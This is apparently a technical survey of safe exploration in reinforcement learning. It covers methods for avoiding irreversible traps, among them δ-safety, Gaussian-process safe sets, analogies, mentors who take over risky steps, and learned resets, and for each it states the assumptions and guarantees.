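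Suppose the agent in the two-action example knows that each risky action has a 1% chance of trapping it, and the recall comes after it has taken all its risky actions. The probability that it can still return is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, after ten risky actions and about 0.895 after eleven. A δ of 0.9 therefore allows ten risky actions, and a δ of 0.98 allows two.

Moldovan and Abbeel usually assume a random recall time, with a probability of 1−γ at each step. At γ = 0.9, the recall comes after nine steps on average. An agent that always takes the risky action then has a probability of 0.1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.92, of still being free when it is recalled, so a δ of 0.9 permits the risky action without limit. At γ = 0.999, the same policy has only a 9% chance of getting back. A safety level therefore means little unless we know how long the agent is likely to be out.

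### Simpler definitions that fail

Safety is a property of the whole policy, so marking certain states or actions as unsafe and forbidding them doesn't work. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with an environment in which two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One policy is safe at a level of 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action that has a 10% chance of leading to a trap, so it is certain to end up there. Similarly, taking the risky action once in the two-action example is 0.99-safe, but repeating it forever leads to the trap.

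δ-safety requires a single return policy that works well across all the models the agent considers possible. Requiring only that each model have some way back would be too weak. Suppose one of two paths leads home and the other to a dead end, and the agent doesn't know which is which. There is a way home in both models, but an agent that has to pick a path gets home only half the time.

Averaging the models and planning with the result is also unsafe. Suppose the way home leads through a door that is either always locked or always unlocked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to open the door succeeds with probability one half, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through. In reality, the agent has a one-half chance of being stuck for good.

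### Why safety is hard to check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about getting home. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables that may be negated, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

In the translation, the agent leaves home, goes to a waiting place and stays there until the recall. Its way back passes through one layer of states per clause, with one state for each of the clause's three variables. The agent can move on from a state only if that variable's value makes the clause true. It doesn't know the values and considers every combination equally likely. It has some chance of getting home exactly when some combination opens a path through every layer, that is, when the formula has a solution.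 An algorithm that could always tell whether the policy is safe could therefore solve 3-SAT. The construction shows only that checking a policy that leaves home is hard, since staying at home is always safe.

### One model instead of many

To avoid this difficulty, Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact condition with a stricter one that a program can check efficiently. They do use the averaged model, but add a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

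σ(s,a) = sum over s′ of E[ min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)) ]

Here P(s′) is the unknown true probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and p(s′) is its average under the agent's belief. The penalty is zero if the agent knows the probabilities and negative if it doesn't. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that if the total reward lies between 0 and 1 in every possible model, its expected value under the belief is at least its value in the averaged model with the penalty included. The probability of getting home lies between 0 and 1, so the program can use this lower bound in place of the exact probability.

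Suppose the door is unlocked with probability 0.8. The penalty for each attempt is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32. If v is the penalised value of standing in front of the door and trying until it opens, then

v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v,

so v = 0.6. The true probability of getting through is 0.8, whereas the averaged model without a penalty gives 1. The bound is therefore safe but too pessimistic, and half the penalty would have given exactly 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel observed the same factor of two in their experiments. In one of their grid worlds, the agent took a step with a 0.8 chance of a way back only when δ was 0.6 or lower.

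### Planning the return before the trip

The calculation has two steps. First, the program finds the best return policy in the averaged model, with a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalty σ for every action before that. This gives a value v(s) for each state, which is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from there. The program then looks for the exploration policy with the highest reward, including a bonus for novelty like the one in R-MAX, subject to the constraint

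E[ sum over t of γᵗ( (1−γ)v(s_t) + γσ(s_t, a_t) ) ] ≥ δ.

The factor 1−γ is the probability that the recall comes at a given step. The return policy can be found separately because the best way home from a state doesn't depend on why the agent went there. Finding the return policy is an ordinary MDP, and finding the exploration policy is then a constrained MDP. Linear programming can solve both efficiently. The method works with any exploration algorithm that uses a novelty bonus.

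After each action, the program updates the belief, makes the agent's current state the new home state, and plans again with the full δ. The guarantee therefore covers only one plan at a time. In the two-action example with δ = 0.98, every new plan can begin with a risky action, so an agent that keeps replanning may still end up in the trap.

The agent also needs a belief that lets it learn about an action before trying it. Moldovan and Abbeel consider correlations between states and actions usually necessary for safe exploration. In their terrain experiments, the height of a square determines whether the robot can enter it and whether it can climb out again, so a robot that sees the height learns about several moves without making any of them. In the two-action example, the agent can't see from outside the trap how dangerous the risky action is. If it initially treats all trap probabilities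 as equally likely, any δ above 0.5 rules out the first try.

### Getting stuck on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method in small grid worlds where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. In their examples, an explorer based on R-MAX dropped into places it could not leave and saw only part of the map. The safe explorer avoided these places and uncovered the whole map in at least one of the worlds. It sometimes rejected a move until it had seen another way back. The safe explorer also uncovered more of the map in randomly generated worlds.

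They then simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with heights taken from satellite data. Each square was 20 metres wide, and the rover could drive up slopes of at most 5 degrees and down slopes of at most 45 degrees. The table shows how much the entropy of the height model, a measure of the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
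|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

Even the strictest of these constraints more than doubled what the rover learned. The unconstrained rover soon drove into a crater and got stuck, so it saw nothing new for most of its steps. Exploration algorithms are efficient only if the agent can always keep exploring, and the constraint kept that possible. A rover that planned with the averaged model and no penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even with δ set to 0.98. At a δ of 1, safe exploration was impossible.

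The result at 0.70 needs some caution because it comes from a single area. A plan at that level may also carry a 30% chance of leaving the rover stranded, so a less lucky rover could have learned very little. The planning times are less of a concern. Instructions from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive, and the rover can drive about 20 metres in that time at top speed, so a few seconds of planning per square would hardly delay it, at least on a computer as fast as the one in the experiment.

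A guaranteed return does not make exploration safe, because the agent can do damage before it returns. The condition can also be too strict. At a high δ, for example, a robot would never leave a shipping crate that it cannot climb back into.

### Places that are safe as well as returnable

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds a direct measure of danger. Every state has an unknown safety value, and the agent must never visit a state whose value is below a fixed threshold. The agent knows exactly where each action leads, so it is unsure only about the safety values.

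The SafeMDP algorithm estimates these safety values with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. From a few noisy measurements, it gives an estimate for every state and a margin of error that grows with distance from the measured states. The algorithm also needs a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the safety value can change per unit of distance. If the value at one spot is at least 3 above the threshold and can change by at most 1 per metre, every place within 3 metres of it is safe.

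SafeMDP starts with a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe, and expands it as follows:

1. It calculates the lowest and highest plausible safety value of each state from the measurements so far.
2. It uses the lowest plausible values and the Lipschitz constant to find further states that must be above the threshold.
3. It keeps only the new states that the agent can reach in one step from the previous safe set, and from which it can return to that set without passing through a state that might be unsafe.
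4. Within the enlarged set, it looks for states where a good measurement would prove further states safe. Of these, it picks the one with the widest range of plausible values.
5. The agent takes the shortest safe path there, measures the safety value, and the process begins again.

The third step is the returnability check. Without it, the agent could enter a state that is safe in itself but from which every move is dangerous.

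Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the agent never visits an unsafe state during the entire run. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds every state that anyone could prove safe to the chosen accuracy without entering an unsafe one. This is stronger than Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee, which covers one plan at a time and doesn't cover how much the agent will explore. SafeMDP also needs less computation because it doesn't solve a large linear program at every step.

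The test again used Martian terrain, an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. When Turchetta and colleagues removed the returnability check, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. When they removed the safety threshold, the rover drove across the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also led to an unsafe move. A version that measured the most uncertain safe place remained safe but covered only a small part of the area.

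However, the rover did not use the settings the proof requires. If the permitted probability of failure is 10%, the theorem's formula gives a margin of more than 100 standard deviations after only ten measurements. The rover would hardly have moved with that margin, so Turchetta and colleagues used about 1.4 standard deviations, which aims at safety in each round but not over the whole run. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good coverage. The test therefore shows that the safety and returnability checks are useful together, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

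### Exploring only what matters

SafeMDP maps the entire safe region, even if the agent needs only one path through it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) describes a more selective method called GoOSE. Another algorithm, which need not consider safety, proposes a place to go. If GoOSE can already prove that the place is safe, the agent goes there. Otherwise, the agent takes measurements at safe places that could help determine whether the proposed place is safe.

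GoOSE keeps two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states that are safe and returnable even at the lowest plausible safety values, and the agent moves only within this set. The optimistic set contains the states that would be safe and returnable at the highest plausible values. If new measurements remove a proposed state from the optimistic set, GoOSE drops it and requests another.

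In 64 simulated trips on Mars, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find its first path, and its exploration cost was about 13% of SafeMDP's. Its worst-case guarantee is the same as SafeMDP's, because it may still have to explore everything if the algorithm that proposes places to visit keeps choosing distant ones.

An agent also has to decide when it has explored enough to concentrate on reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) have the agent first expand the safe region, as in SafeMDP, and then maximise its reward inside that region. They add a test that can end the expansion early. The agent computes the best policy assuming that every state already proved safe gives its lowest plausible reward, and that every state still in doubt is safe and gives its highest plausible reward. If that policy stays inside the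 proven region, further exploration cannot increase the reward, so the agent stops exploring.

Wachi and Sui prove that, again with high probability, the final policy is close to the best policy within the region that the agent could prove safe from its starting point. If the highest reward lies beyond a dangerous area, the agent can miss it and the theorem still holds.

These methods all rely on Gaussian processes, whose update time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only the running totals of the states around it, so an update always takes about the same time. In experiments on artificial grids and Martian terrain, the new algorithm found nearly three times as many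 safe states as the Gaussian-process method, in a fraction of the time and without a safety violation.

The simpler estimate averages over places with different safety values, which causes an error that more data cannot remove. Murali and colleagues include the largest possible value of this error in the safety margin. The agent still needs a safe starting set, a known Lipschitz constant and complete knowledge of where its actions lead.

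### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

A rover's wheels can slip, so its moves have random outcomes. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to such moves. Its agent accepts a state only if it can reach the state and return to the initial safe set without leaving the safe states on the way, however its moves turn out. Shinde and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a robot arm that had to handle unfamiliar objects safely. The agent doesn't need to know which places are dangerous, but it does need the probabilities of its moves, which a robot in an unfamiliar building may not know.

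*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) considers the opposite case, where the results of moves are deterministic but unknown. It assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar results, and that the designer knows how similar. Suppose a command has taken a robot from one spot to point B, and the Lipschitz constant for positions is 1.5. The same command from a spot 10 cm away must then take the robot somewhere inside a circle of radius 15 cm around B. Each further recorded move gives another circle, and the result must lie where all the circles overlap. The robot may try the command only if it could get back to its safe set from every point in the overlap. If the constants are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. Constants that are too small can make a dangerous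 move look safe, while overestimates only slow exploration.

The 2025 paper *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* applies a related idea to machines with continuous, nonlinear motion. The controller keeps every motion model that fits the data and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. Starting from a known safe set, it steers the machine to where the models still disagree by more than a chosen tolerance. The paper includes a proof that this process ends in bounded time and explores as much as is safely possible at that tolerance.

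Safe exploration is hardest when the results of an agent's actions are both random and unknown. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) compare this case to Philippe Petit's 1974 walk on a wire between two skyscrapers. A sensible walker first practises on a similar wire a few feet off the ground. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), lets an agent learn about a dangerous action by repeating a safe one that resembles it. To do this, ASE is given a list of analogies, which specify how closely the results of one action match those of another.

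ASE follows the policy that looks best under optimistic assumptions, but only if it can prove that every state on the way is safe. If it can't, it tries safe actions whose results would help prove it. An action is safe if the agent can afterwards return to its initial safe set with probability 1 without taking a dangerous action. To prove this, the agent has to know every possible outcome, including rare ones, so the designer must supply a minimum probability for any possible outcome. If the minimum is 1%, the agent can rule out an outcome with 99% confidence after trying the action 459 times without seeing that outcome.

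Suppose the two-action example came with a practice version in which somebody frees the agent from the trap. The agent would fall into the practice trap about once in a hundred tries, learn that the real risky action can trap it too, and never take the real one. A δ-safe agent might still take the real risky action a few times, because it accepts a small chance of never getting back.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action in a run of any length. They emphasise that a high probability of safety at each separate step would not be enough, because the agent would then be certain to do something dangerous over a long enough run. They also prove a limit on the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy. Besides the analogies and the minimum probability, the proof requires every action on an unfamiliar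 way back to be very similar to one already proved safe.

In a grid of islands surrounded by danger, ordinary exploration algorithms entered between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states on average, even though they could also use the analogies. In a simple platform game, the range was 83 to 768. Roderick and colleagues also built cautious versions of these algorithms for comparison. Neither ASE nor the cautious versions entered any unsafe states in either environment, but ASE took far fewer poor actions before it found a good policy.

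### What each method must know in advance

The table shows what the designer has to supply for each method.

| Method | Where the agent starts | How actions move the agent | What connects familiar and unfamiliar places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A home state | A correct initial belief about the probabilities | Correlations within that belief |
| SafeMDP, GoOSE, Wachi and Sui's method | A safe set | Known, no randomness | A Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant for safety |
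| Murali and colleagues' method | A safe set | Known, no randomness | A Lipschitz constant for safety and reward |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | A set in which the agent can always stay safe | Known probabilities | A Gaussian process with a limit on how fast safety changes |
| Bıyık and colleagues' method | A safe set with known paths inside it | Unknown, no randomness | Lipschitz constants for the results of actions |
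| ASE | A safe set in which the agent can move freely | Unknown and random, with a known minimum probability | Analogies between actions |

The last column matters most because it lets the agent draw conclusions about places it has not visited. Those conclusions are unreliable when a danger has no warning signs nearby, such as thin ice that looks like thick ice. The methods that assume less about how actions move the agent need stronger assumptions here. ASE, for instance, can learn moves whose outcomes are random and initially unknown, but somebody has to supply a safe place to practise similar moves first.

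### Learning which steps are reversible

Some methods are designed to learn from experience which actions an agent can reverse, so nobody has to specify them. One method, Reversibility-Aware Exploration, trains a neural network on the order in which events occur. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes the network as predicting whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. In recordings of a kitchen, for example, plates often break but never become whole again, so a network could learn that breaking a plate is irreversible. The same paper proposes PAINT, which trains a classifier to detect when the agent is already in an irreversible state. Related methods train a second policy to bring the agent back to its starting point.

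*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the earlier network because its predictions depend on how the agent behaved while collecting the data, it considers only a fixed stretch of time, it uses one threshold for all actions, and it never reverses a harmful step that the agent has already taken. The 2025 method instead estimates how reversible each action is in each state, uses these estimates to shape what the agent learns, and adds a rollback that undoes selected steps. The method stores its values in tables, as in ordinary Q-learning, so it suits small environments. The rollback also works only if the step can be undone, which is easy in a simulator but impossible after a helicopter crash.

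Learned reversibility needs less prior knowledge than methods that require a safe starting set or a Lipschitz constant, but it provides weaker protection. Like risk measures estimated from experience, it misses dangers the agent has not yet encountered. In the two-action example, an agent would rate the risky action as perfectly reversible until it first fell into the trap.

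## What can stand in for ergodicity?

Methods that preserve the agent's ability to return to safety need a safe starting state and some way to judge untried actions in advance. Without such knowledge, an agent in an environment with traps can't tell a harmless action from a ruinous one without trying it, as the Heaven or Hell problem shows. The missing information must come from outside the agent's own trial and error. It can come from a mentor who acts in the agent's place, a reset that undoes the agent's mistakes, or knowledge that a designer supplies before the agent starts.

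### An adviser who avoids traps

Kosoy lets the agent hand any step over to an adviser. The adviser acts in the agent's place, and the agent observes both the action and its result. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that lowers the best attainable long-run reward, and must take a best long-run action with a probability above some fixed ε. Kosoy calls such an adviser "ε-sane".

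If the environment has no traps, even an adviser that acts at random can be sane, so the agent may end up performing far better than its adviser. But in the two-action example, a sane adviser can never take the risky action, because even a 1% chance of the trap lowers the expected long-run reward.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both the environment's transition probabilities and the habits of an adviser who is sane in that environment. Learning then goes as follows:

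1. The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs, and for a fixed number of steps it follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If the adviser might take this action under every one of them, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise the agent normally hands the step to the adviser.
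4. The agent updates its beliefs after each observation and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

With rewards between 0 and 1, Kosoy proves that for γ close enough to 1,

average regret per step ≤ C × [ N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1) × (1−γ) ]^(1/4).

Here N is the number of hypotheses, A the number of actions, and C an unspecified constant, while τ measures how bad a recoverable mistake is. The agent's effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth, and the number of steps the agent hands over grows only about tenfold.

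The bound is useful only over long horizons. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, it falls below the trivial limit of one point per step only when the horizon exceeds about 28 million steps. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular γ.

### Asking for a trial run

An agent can also get help from someone who doesn't know which actions are good. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the learner request a roll-out, or trial run, of a policy it specifies. In a large class of environments with traps, their algorithm's regret grows as √T over T steps, while the number of roll-out steps it requests grows only as the logarithm of T. The algorithm also did better than R-MAX and UCRL in some illustrative grid worlds.

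In the two-action example, enough trials of the risky action would reveal the trap. The agent would never have to enter it if something else, such as a simulator or an expendable copy of the machine, ran those trials.

The guarantee also depends on how much damage an irreversible action can do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the worst case, both regret and the number of roll-outs grow in proportion to T.

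### Deferring when there is something to learn

Kosoy and Maillard both assume a finite number of states. Cohen and colleagues, who proved the theorem about destroyed or incapacitated agents, wanted an agent that could act in any computable environment, where the same situation may never recur. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. At each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected return under its current beliefs or lets the mentor act.

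The hard part is deciding when to defer. If the probability of deferring simply shrank on a fixed schedule, Mentee might miss features of the environment that show up only rarely. Its rule therefore depends on how much it expects to learn:

1. Mentee keeps a probability for each possible environment and for each policy the mentor might have.
2. For every length m, it predicts what would happen if the mentor took over for m steps, and how far the result would shift these probabilities on average. The expected shift, expressed as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the information gain.
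3. It combines the gains into a probability of deferring:

sum over m and k of [ 1/(m²(m+1)) ] × min( 1, (η/m) × G(m,k) )

G(m,k) is the information gain that Mentee, k steps ago, expected from m steps with the mentor, where k runs from 0 to m−1. The designer sets the constant η. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability. The terms for earlier steps keep the probability up for a while, so the mentor has a chance to complete manoeuvres that take several consecutive steps.

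Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If its probability of deferring to the mentor kept returning to 1%, say, it would gain information without limit, so the probability must go to zero. By then Mentee can accurately predict the results of both its own policy and the mentor's, so it would detect if the mentor's were better. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that Mentee's expected return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

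However, as with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from Mentee's current state, so the guarantee still holds if Mentee is in a trap. Cohen and colleagues also claim safety only for Mentee's exploration. Suppose the mentor always takes the careful action in the two-action example, but Mentee starts with a high probability that the risky one is harmless. Mentee may then take the risky action because its expected return is higher. The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter also has a mentor, but it guards against this kind of overconfidence.

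Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. An agent that blindly entered ten new cells would have about an 11% chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

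Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps. The conditions were favourable because the mentor had the location of every trap and Mentee started with information about what kinds of things a cell could contain.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

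Mentee's guarantees hold only in the limit and don't say how long learning takes. In 2024 Plaut and colleagues proposed a model that allows more definite answers. On each step, the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action according to the mentor's own policy. Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe if none has happened before. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs:

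μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never sees these payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was.

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal here. Suppose that on each of 10,000 steps the agent takes a 1% risk that the mentor would have avoided. This is a risk of 1/√T per step for a run of T = 10,000 steps. Risks of that size add up to √T, which is sublinear, yet the agent's chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of surviving the whole run to go to zero as the planned run gets longer, along with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

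The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalisation. For any two situations s and s′,

| μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′) | ≤ L × distance between s and s′.

Under this assumption, an answer from a similar situation is nearly as safe as a new one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for the same treatment. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, using the answer for one spot on the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most half a percentage point. If the danger rises abruptly at 3 mm, the assumption may fail when similarity depends only on width. A better description of the situation would then have to place the two spots far apart.

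### Why a few questions may not be enough

Local generalisation alone doesn't solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor a sublinear number of questions, the worst-case difference between their chances of survival goes to 1 as T grows. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to survive, while the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the agent knows L and the entire sequence of situations in advance.

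In this construction, each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly dangerous action, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The dangerous action is harmless at the edges of a section and most harmful in the middle, so the payoffs still satisfy local generalisation.

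Suppose L is 1, the line has about 31,600 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the rest, so it makes about 484,000 wrong choices. Each has at most about a 1-in-63,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but together they leave the agent with a 2% chance of surviving the run.

The construction works because the mentor's policy has no pattern that extends across sections. The agent can do better if the policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies in a class can produce every combination of two actions. For example, rules of the form "operate if the spot is wider than c" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single spot, c can be chosen to produce either decision, but no c leads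 to an operation on a 2 mm spot and not on a 3 mm one. In the negative result, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if situations are not too concentrated. For some number σ, the probability of any set of situations must be at most 1/σ times its probability under a fixed reference distribution. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof needs a finite Littlestone dimension instead. This stricter measure bounds how many mistakes the adversary can force on a learner when some policy in the class is always right.

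### From ordinary learning to safe learning

The 2024 paper covers the avoidance of catastrophe but not the pursuit of reward. It left open whether an agent can learn to earn high reward in a single run with irreversible actions if both its regret and its questions must be sublinear. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. Their proof converts an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one through three reductions:

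1. **Occasional feedback.** They start with a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer after every step. The new version asks at random, on average k times in T steps, and learns only from those answers. Its bound on the expected number of mistakes is at most T/k times what the original algorithm's would be over k steps.
2. **Small mistakes.** Before the agent takes the predicted action, it checks whether the mentor has taken that same action in a situation within a distance ε. If not, it asks. By local generalisation, each remaining mistake adds at most Lε to the risk.
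3. **High reward.** The same algorithm also works in an MDP. If R bounds the total risk that the agent's mistakes add in the catastrophe model, then the agent's regret in the MDP is at most (T+1) × R.

The last reduction is surprising because avoiding catastrophe in a particular environment usually doesn't ensure high reward there. It works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Some of these functions describe where actions lead, so an agent with a small R is unlikely to end up in very different states from the mentor. The proof adds the loss from reaching worse states, at most T × R, to the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches, at most R.

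If n numbers describe each situation, Plaut and colleagues choose k and ε so that regret and questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The bounds also contain factors for L, σ, the complexity of the policy class and the spread of the situations. Since the exponent is below 1, the agent's loss per step and its rate of asking both go to zero. If we leave out the extra factors, the agent asks about 32,000 questions and makes about 32 mistakes in one dimension with a million steps. With ε at 0.001, the mistakes add about 0.03 to the total risk, and the bound on regret is about 32,000 points.

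### The cost of many dimensions

The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, so the guarantee quickly becomes weak. The table shows the leading term of the bound on the number of questions, without the other factors.

| Dimensions n | Steps with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run needed to bring this down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
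| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

The agent needs an earlier answer near almost every situation it meets. If "near" means within about a tenth of the range in each dimension, ten answers can cover a line and a hundred a square, but a ten-dimensional cube takes about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 bound by Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko has the same exponent, although it assumes that all errors are recoverable. The poor scaling therefore seems to come from the infinite state space rather than the traps.

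Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one. It also assumes that the agent observes the state completely and knows which class of policies the mentor's policy belongs to.

### Resets and simulators

Most reinforcement learning uses restarts instead of mentors, so an agent that falls into a trap is stuck only until the episode ends. But restarts can change which policy is best. Suppose the two-action example restarts every 50 steps. Always taking the risky action then earns about 78 points per episode on average, compared with 50 for the careful action, even though 39% of episodes end in the trap. An agent trained this way learns to take the risky action on every step. If it later runs without restarts,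 it falls into the trap after only 100 steps on average and never gets out.

A simulator avoids this problem if its episodes are long enough, and it also makes falls harmless. But it has to include the trap at roughly the right probability. At γ = 0.999, the best action changes at a trap probability of about 0.1%, so if the simulator's probability is 0.05% and the true one is 1%, the agent will learn the wrong policy however long it trains. Kosoy similarly points out that simulations of surgery, rescue work and expensive machines such as spaceships may not capture every detail that matters.

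Another option is to temporarily make mistakes in the real environment easier to recover from. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents trying to keep their children's surroundings nearly ergodic: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." The parents hope that by the time the protection ends, the child will know which unknown dangers to leave alone.

### Learning to reset

Manual resets are slow and expensive, since a robot can't collect data while it waits for a person. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then returns the robot to its starting position. The reset policy also limits what the forward policy may do:

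1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The program estimates how well the reset policy would do after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is the estimated probability of getting back.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person resets the robot.

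Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation. When a robot arm had to push a puck to a target, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. When a running robot could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets and earned substantially more reward, probably because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom.

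The program keeps several estimates of the chance of getting back. In a small grid world, the agent explored efficiently when the program cancelled an action only if all the estimates were below the threshold. With more cautious rules, which cancelled an action if any one estimate or the average was below the threshold, the agent failed to solve the task at high thresholds. The choice of rule made little difference in the more complex robot tasks.

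Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has needed a manual reset from that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed out of reach.

PAINT, the later method from *When to Ask for Help*, learns more from each manual reset. Whenever the agent requests one, a person also labels which of the recent states were irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too, so the person only has to find the first, and a binary search takes about 17 checks for 100,000 steps. PAINT trains a classifier on these labels, and the agent requests a reset when the classifier's estimated probability that the current state is irreversible is above 50%.

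In simulated object-handling tasks, PAINT needed around 100 manual resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. The agent needed fewer resets as training went on, but it still enters irreversible states while it explores. This is acceptable if a person can pick up a dropped mug, but not if the first mistake destroys the robot.

### Knowledge supplied in advance

Kosoy remarks that if a person can do a task, the necessary knowledge already exists, and the problem is transferring it to the algorithm. A mentor transfers it through examples. A designer can write some of it down, although much of what people know is intuitive and hard to formalise.

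The most direct form of knowledge that can stand in for ergodicity is a list of the actions that cause catastrophe, which the agent then never takes. Safety filters rely on this kind of knowledge. The 2026 work on multichain MDPs uses a less demanding form, a map of the possible transitions.

The agent may instead know one safe policy but not the exact safety constraint. Plaut and colleagues describe two methods of this kind, from 2021 and 2024. Both also assume that the agent restarts periodically and can observe the safety costs. The known policy's cost has to be strictly below the limit, because the difference leaves room for exploration. Suppose the limit is an expected cost of 0.1 per episode and the safe policy costs 0.02. If an untested policy might cost as much as 1, the agent can try it in about 8% of episodes and stay within the limit. This makes sense for small, repeatable costs,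 but not if a single violation is a permanent disaster.

Recorded data can provide a weaker kind of prior knowledge. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial data set could replace many of the agent's questions to the mentor, who would no longer need to cover every region of the state space. But data from careful operators rarely show what happens when someone is careless. If every record in the two-action example shows the careful action, the data contain no evidence about the risky one. The agent can then either stay safe by copying the operators or guess what the risky action would do.

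### When the substitute is wrong

Each of these methods replaces ergodicity with another assumption, and the consequences of a false assumption vary widely.

| Substitute | What has to be right | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's adviser | The adviser never risks a trap, and the true hypothesis is on the list | The agent concludes that a trap is harmless |
| Mentee's mentor | The mentor avoids disaster, and Mentee's beliefs generalise well | Mentee enters a trap when it acts on its own |
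| Plaut and colleagues' mentor | The mentor acts safely, and the agent recognises unfamiliar situations | The agent copies unsafe actions or fails to ask |
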